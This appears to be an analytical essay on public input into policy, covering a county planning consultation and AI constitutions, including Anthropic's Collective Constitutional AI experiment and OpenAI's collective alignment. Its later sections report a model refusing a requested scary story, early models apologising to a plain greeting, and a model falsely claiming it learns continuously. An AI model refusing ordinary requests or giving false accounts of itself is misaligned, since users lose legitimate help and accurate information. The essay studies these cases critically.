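| Topic summaries and votes, April 2025 | The public and the volunteer groups | The volunteers used them in their recommendations |
| Nine priority initiatives, April 2026 | The Fiscal Court | Presented, with no reported vote to adopt them |
| Community Preferences Analysis, 2026 | The Planning Commission | In use for draft goals and objectives |
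| Comprehensive plan, due by the end of 2027 | The county | Still in preparation |

Residents have influenced the planners' work, but the consultation has not yet produced a land-use policy. If the new plan passes, the county can compare it with the 2025 votes.

### What officials prefer

No published study seems to have surveyed officials on whether they prefer a consensus statement or a slate, or observed how they use each. Claims about usability therefore rest on argument and on cases like these. But officials in both Taiwan and Warren County received lists of separate points with rates of agreement, so neither case shows how an official would have handled C alone or a proportional slate.

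Evidence of what officials want is limited. Gorman told County News that the county wanted as many diverse ideas as possible and wanted to see what consensus it could build from them. The planners later asked for one document showing both agreement and disagreement. Both preferences favour a combined output, but they come from one county, whose officials had chosen to run the consultation and had good reason to want it to succeed.

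Researchers could run a proper test without much difficulty. They could give some officials C, others A, B and D with the size of each bloc, and a third group both, then ask everyone to write a one-page recommendation. They could measure how long the officials took, whether they knew afterwards how many residents opposed a closure, and whether they could name a drawback of their own proposal. Asking residents to judge the recommendations would also be useful, since officials may find an output convenient because it lets them ignore objections.

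### Early and late consultation

The best output also depends on when the consultation takes place. Early in policy-making, when the options are still open, an official mainly needs to learn what people want and what she has overlooked. A slate helps with this, particularly if it includes demands from small blocs. If the city hears the demand for step-free buses before it signs a new bus contract, it can require them at little extra cost.

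A single consensus statement can do harm at this stage by removing options before anyone has examined them. If the council received only C, its staff would probably study weekend closures and might never learn what a full closure with better buses would cost. A statement that also records what the group still disputes avoids this problem. Tessler and colleagues suggest using such a statement as the agenda for later talks, much as Taiwan used its list of statements.

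Late in the process there is usually a draft, and the official needs to know whether people can accept it and what would have to change. At that stage, everyone has to work on a single text. The American rules for allocating donor kidneys reached this stage after years of argument. Critics had asked whether the old system discriminated against elderly patients and took too little account of medical urgency. The new system, developed through many rounds of feedback, uses a single formula that weighs ten factors.

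A slate is less useful by then because it reopens questions the drafters have already settled, though it is still useful if they settled them badly. If R hears about the closure only when the order is ready to sign, a slate or a written dissent may be its last chance to mention the buses. The council would then have to choose between delaying the order and ignoring 15 people who cannot climb steps.

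Warren County is now moving from the early stage to the late one. In 2025 it asked one open question and accepted almost any answer. In the current round it is asking residents about draft goals and what they want for particular areas. The planners know from the 2025 votes where people disagree about land use, so they could show residents those disagreements next to the draft goals and ask which compromise they would accept.

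## Writing a constitution for an AI model

A *constitution* is a written set of principles for how an AI model should behave, and the developer trains the model to follow it. The same text then shapes the answers every user gets, including users who disagree with it. Warren County's planners can discuss what a vague goal means before anybody builds a house. Once a model is in use, its developer has no similar chance to discuss a vague principle before the model applies it.

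Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its document a "constitution". OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. According to *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), OpenAI released a first draft in May 2024 so that people could understand and discuss the choices behind its models' behaviour.

### How the text enters training

Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, uses the constitution to create training data. The developer starts with prompts and two possible responses to each. A grader model picks the response that better fits a given principle. The developer uses these choices to train a preference model that scores responses, then trains the chatbot to write responses that score highly.

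Developers previously relied on crowdworkers to choose between responses. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that a list of principles is easier for the public to understand and debate than thousands of opaque choices. This is an advantage for collective input, because people can vote on each written principle.

However, readers cannot tell from the principles alone how the model will weigh them. One principle may favour frank answers and another gentle ones. If the grader applies them separately, training determines the balance between the two, and nobody has to write it down.

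Vague principles also affect a model differently from a city council. The council can do nothing with V, the statement that the centre should be pleasant and accessible, but a model told to be respectful still has to answer users, so it relies on whatever idea of respect it picked up from its other training. This can work fairly well. *C3AI* (2025) cites research in which a few general principles about the good of humanity made models relatively harmless, while specific principles gave finer control. But when the public supplies only general principles, the developer's data and methods determine most of their meaning.

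### 1,002 Americans and 275 statements

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project ran the best-documented attempt to write an AI model's constitution with the public. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The project recruited 1,002 adults who matched the US population by age, gender, income and geography. Participants had to be somewhat familiar with generative AI, because people who weren't had submitted off-topic statements in the pilots.

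Participants used Polis to vote on short rules for a chatbot. The organisers supplied 21 rules as examples, seven of which drew on principles in Anthropic's constitution. Participants could add rules once they had voted on 30, or on every available rule if there were fewer than 30. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

Moderators from the Collective Intelligence Project then removed about three-quarters of the statements, which left 275. Most reasons for removal were uncontroversial, such as duplication or nonsense. But they also dropped "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to report anything. A model that can send emails could report illegal activity, so a developer today would need to put that statement to a vote.

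### The threshold and what it excluded

The participants fell into two groups based on their votes, with 708 and 386 people in the raw data. The organisers ranked the statements by Polis's score for agreement across groups and kept those that scored at least 0.723. Since the score multiplies the two groups' agreement rates, a statement passed if slightly more than 85 per cent of each group agreed with it. If one group was unanimous, agreement from about 72 per cent of the other was enough. Fewer than half of the 275 statements passed.

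This gave the smaller group considerable power. If all 386 of its members had voted on a statement, about 107 of them could have kept it out by disagreeing or passing, even with everyone else in favour. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* calls the process "a kind of rule by the majority", which is only partly right. A minority spread thinly across both groups could still be outvoted, but a bare majority could not have added a statement to the list.

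Huang and colleagues set the threshold to match the length of Anthropic's existing constitution, not according to a view about how much agreement is enough. They counted 95 distinct ideas in the constitution and took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95. They wanted a text of similar length because they didn't know whether training would work with a much longer or shorter one. If Anthropic's constitution had contained fewer ideas, public statements would have needed more agreement to be included.

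Some statements did not reach the constitution because few people liked them, including "AI should be an ordained minister". Others were left out because the groups disagreed about them, including one that the AI should put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and one that it should put personal responsibility and liberty above collective welfare.

Both values still reached the constitution. One principle favours the response that most encourages the common good, and another favours the response that most respects human autonomy. People in both groups could accept each value by itself, so the filter removed only the statements that ranked them. If a user asks for help getting round a limit on watering the garden during a drought, the first principle supports the community and the second supports the gardener, so the model has to choose between them.

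Huang and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They included each principle independently, which left the trade-offs "up to the model", and they write that such choices need much more human input.

### From statements to principles

The organisers merged similar statements and rewrote them in the form that Constitutional AI uses. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Three statements against racism, sexism and discrimination became a single principle. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) lists the resulting 75 principles alongside the company's own 58.

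Merging duplicates prevented an idea from gaining weight just because several people had submitted it independently, but it also removed information about how often people had raised the idea. Anthropic's account of the experiment, *Collective Constitutional AI*, says that keeping duplicates might have preserved majority opinions better, and that the team was unsure whether it had made the right choice. The organisers gave all the principles equal weight, although participants probably cared more about some than others.

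The public constitution is therefore a list of single-point statements filtered for agreement across groups. It is not a consensus statement, because nobody voted on the whole list or on the merged wording. It is also not a proportional slate, because neither group received principles of its own. If the city used the same threshold, only V would pass, with its score of 0.90.

Some of the 75 principles are about as informative as V, favouring the response that is "most acceptable", "most worthwhile" or has "the most good qualities". Others are more specific, such as the one on adaptability to people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues found roughly 50 per cent overlap in ideas with Anthropic's constitution. The public's list emphasised objectivity and accessibility more, and it more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid.

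*Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) describes the same figure as 50 per cent divergence and cites it as evidence that democratic input would produce different rules. That inference is fair, but many of the differences are not conflicts. For example, a developer could add the principle on disabilities to Anthropic's list without removing anything.

### What changed in the model

Huang and colleagues trained two small models identically except for the constitution. The "Public" model used the 75 principles and the "Standard" model used Anthropic's 58. The helpfulness and harmlessness ratings in the table come from people who compared the models' answers. Claude Instant 1.2, an existing model, has a rating of 0.

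| Test | Public model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language, correct answers | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics, correct answers | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The public's rules did not make the model less capable. The Standard model led on harmlessness by 22 points, a small gap that means raters would prefer it about 53 per cent of the time. Huang and colleagues call the gap barely statistically significant, while Anthropic reports that it found no significant difference.

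The clearest gain was on a test of social stereotypes, in which a model answers questions that do not give enough information for a definite answer. The Public model showed less bias than the Standard model in all nine categories, including disability, age and race. The emphasis on accessibility may explain why the reduction was especially large for disability.

On political questions, both models' answers were somewhat closer to those of liberals than of conservatives. The Public model matched every political group's answers less well than the Standard model did, by two to three percentage points. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. A constitution based on what both groups accept produced a model whose answers were less like either group's. That is reasonable if the aim is impartiality, but it does not reflect the range of opinion well.

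None of these tests measured whether the models followed their principles. Huang and colleagues instead give examples that they chose to show differences between the models. When a user asked for a very scary story about death, the Standard model wrote one and the Public model refused. The public constitution contains the principle "Choose the response that is least scary". Most people who voted for it were probably thinking of chatbots that frighten their users, rather than users who ask for a scary story.

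Another question was whether the model could learn new things. The Standard model correctly answered that it did not change with new experiences. The Public model answered "Absolutely!" and claimed that it learned continuously. This fits a public principle about showing improvement, but it is hard to reconcile with the several principles about truthfulness. A single exchange is weak evidence, but it shows that leaving the trade-offs between principles to the model can result in a false answer to a user.

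Decisions outside the constitution also affected the models' behaviour. Early versions of both models were so cautious that they could respond to "hey" with an apology for earlier harmful answers. Anthropic fixed this by giving less weight to the harmlessness data, without changing any principle. The public had no say in that weight, and a developer who publishes only the constitution leaves out part of what determines the model's behaviour.

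### A slate on chatbot personalisation

Fish and colleagues also tried a proportional slate on a question about AI before they used one on abortion. In November 2023, with a grant from OpenAI, they asked 100 US residents how far chatbots should adapt to their users. The participants considered three scenarios, described the rules they wanted and rated six example statements. GPT-4 then produced five statements, each with a rule, a reason and an example.

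Fish and colleagues found that GPT-4 tended to write bland text when it had to satisfy many people at once, so they also had it write statements for small groups of like-minded participants and chose from the resulting pool. Four of the five final statements were written for these groups.

A new sample of 100 people rated the slate on a five-level scale. The researchers matched 20 people to each statement, and 75 of the 100 said that theirs captured their full opinion "perfectly", 18 said "mostly", and seven chose "somewhat" or lower. These figures cannot be compared with those from the later abortion survey, which used a different scale.

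Four of the five statements said nearly the same thing, that chatbots should protect privacy and let users control their data. The other said that personalisation should never lead to false or misleading information. This repetition was roughly proportional. The researchers read the first sample's answers and found that 72 of the 100 people had raised privacy or user control, although the introduction had mentioned neither.

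The five statements don't contradict each other, so a developer could adopt all of them. The slate mainly shows what people consider most important. On a topic like this, a single consensus statement might have worked almost as well. One of the six example statements, written before anyone had answered, was that chatbots should always offer an opt-out. In the first sample, 49 people rated it "perfectly" and only three rated it "poorly" or "not at all".

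The slate also did not represent a few people who disagreed with the rest. Three of the seven less satisfied participants thought the benefits of using all available data outweighed the risks to privacy. Under BJR, the test of proportionality, a group that small is not entitled to one of the five statements. But if personalisation is a setting that each user controls, those three people can switch it on.

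### Putting a divided slate to work

A slate is harder to use when blocs want opposite behaviour. Suppose the 100 residents also consider whether an AI model should write a one-sided campaign speech for anyone who asks. Fifty-five say yes, 30 want it to refuse, and 15 would allow the speech if the model adds the strongest opposing arguments. Suppose too that the model must never help anyone make a biological weapon, even though five residents think it should answer every question.

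The developer could put all the positions into the constitution in proportion and train on them directly. The grader would then choose the plain speech over a refusal at least 55 per cent of the time. The preference model would learn to score the speech higher, and training for high scores would probably teach the chatbot to write it nearly every time. Proportional input would thus produce the behaviour the majority wanted, and the 30 people who wanted a refusal would gain almost nothing.

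Research on *pluralistic alignment*, building models that serve people with different values, offers better uses for a slate. The developer could train one model to present several views, let users choose among those views, match the model's answers to the spread of opinion, or train a separate model for each bloc.

Presenting several views works well when a user asks what people think about AI and campaign speeches. The model can describe the three positions and say how many people hold each. It works less well when the user asks for the speech itself, since the model cannot both write it and refuse. If it writes the speech and adds the opposing arguments, it has adopted the position of the 15. In the weapon example, the model may explain that some people want no restrictions, but it cannot include the instructions as one of the views.

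**Letting users choose.** The developer could offer a setting for each position, so that the 55 get their speeches and the 30 get refusals. That would satisfy people who care only about their own conversations. But someone who wants the model to refuse is probably worried about other people's speeches, which her own setting wouldn't affect. The default also matters, because some users will never look for the setting. A setting would defeat the purpose of the rule about the weapon, since anyone who wanted the instructions would choose the permissive option.

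**Matching the spread of opinion.** The model could write the plain speech 55 per cent of the time, refuse 30 per cent and add counterarguments in the remaining cases. This would be useful for simulating a survey, but a user who gets a refusal can ask again, and five attempts give about a 98 per cent chance of getting the plain speech at least once. If the model gave weapon instructions 5 per cent of the time, to match the five residents who want no restrictions, someone who asked 50 times would have a 92 per cent chance of getting them.

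Developers could train a separate model for each bloc, with its own constitution and its own answer to conflicts between principles. This suits communities that use separate systems, such as schools with different rules about political material. It is also expensive, and Anthropic's team doubted that it could have trained even its two small models without close help from the developers of Constitutional AI. A bloc of 15 people might never get its own model, and people who wanted weapon instructions would look for the model with the weakest rules.

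A safety rule therefore has to apply under all four arrangements, and the developer should decide on it before dividing anything among blocs. The rule also should not depend on an agreement threshold like the one in Collective Constitutional AI. If 30 per cent of one group had passed on the weapon rule because they found it confusing, that threshold would have excluded it.

This lets the developer avoid public input, because almost any preference can be described as a safety rule. Outsiders can check for this only if the developer publishes the fixed rules with a reason for each. The fixed rules can then form a shared constitution, and a slate can guide the settings and defaults for everything else. The campaign speech might be covered by a fixed rule or left to the slate, depending on how much harm the developer expects from mass political persuasion.

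### OpenAI's collective alignment

OpenAI has used public input to revise its existing Model Spec. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies with around 1,000 people. *Collective alignment* (2025) then described a more developed exercise with about 1,000 participants, all of whom could read English. They lived in 19 countries, with roughly a third in the United States.

These participants ranked responses rather than voting on rules. Each reviewed between five and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible responses to each prompt and explained their choices. A reasoning model then ranked the same responses by how well they followed the Model Spec. On average, people agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

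The 80 per cent agreement is encouraging for OpenAI but hard to interpret. It could mean that everyone disagreed with the Spec on a fifth of the rankings, or that a bloc of about 200 people, a fifth of the total, disagreed with it on nearly all of them. The model that did the ranking had also learned from data about human preferences, so some of the agreement may not come from the text of the Spec.

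OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals by having a researcher read the responses and by using an automated process to test whether a new wording would bring the rankings closer to people's own. Staff then adopted some proposals, postponed some and rejected others on principle or because they were impractical. OpenAI says it was less likely to accept changes to rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy, especially platform-level rules. It did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

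The exercise focused on preferences that participants shared and produced a set of changes to a single document. OpenAI recognises that no single default will satisfy everyone and mentions "multiple defaults" for different perspectives as future work. Multiple defaults would be closer to a proportional set of statements.

### Who has the final say

| Exercise | What participants did | What came out | Where readers can find disagreement |
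|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | Voted on rules and added their own | 75 principles for an experimental model | In the public voting data and some rejected statements |
| Chatbot personalisation pilot, 2023 | Wrote out their views and rated examples | A slate of five statements | In the participants' full answers |
| OpenAI's collective alignment, 2025 | Ranked responses and gave reasons | Changes to the Model Spec | In a public data set |

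All three exercises published the material that lets outsiders study disagreement. But the rules in both developers' exercises kept a single set of defaults, so a user who reads them cannot tell which defaults divided the public.

Anthropic has since published a new constitution for Claude. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* argues that openness about such a text does not give it democratic authority, because no public body has the power to decide the principles. The article calls this frustrating in Anthropic's case because the company's own experiment showed that public input was feasible.

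*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research on the two technologies, concludes that developers do not seem to have meaningfully adopted democratic methods for alignment and have little incentive to give up control. This conclusion may be slightly too harsh on OpenAI, which adopted some changes, though its own staff chose them. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls the Spec an evolving document and says the company is investing in public feedback such as collective alignment.

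*Living constitutions* (2026) proposes a participatory process for continuing to develop a constitution over time. Regular revision would help with rules that depend on what models can do, such as the rejected statement about reporting crimes. It would not by itself settle whether the revised text should have one default or several.

A developer could start by combining Anthropic's and OpenAI's methods. Anthropic's participants voted on rules without seeing how a model would apply them, and OpenAI's ranked responses without commenting on the rules directly. People who saw the rule "least scary" next to a refused ghost story might have reworded it. The developer could ask people to vote on each draft rule alongside a few responses that a model following it would give. It could then publish the default it chose with the remaining objections and the number of people who held each one.
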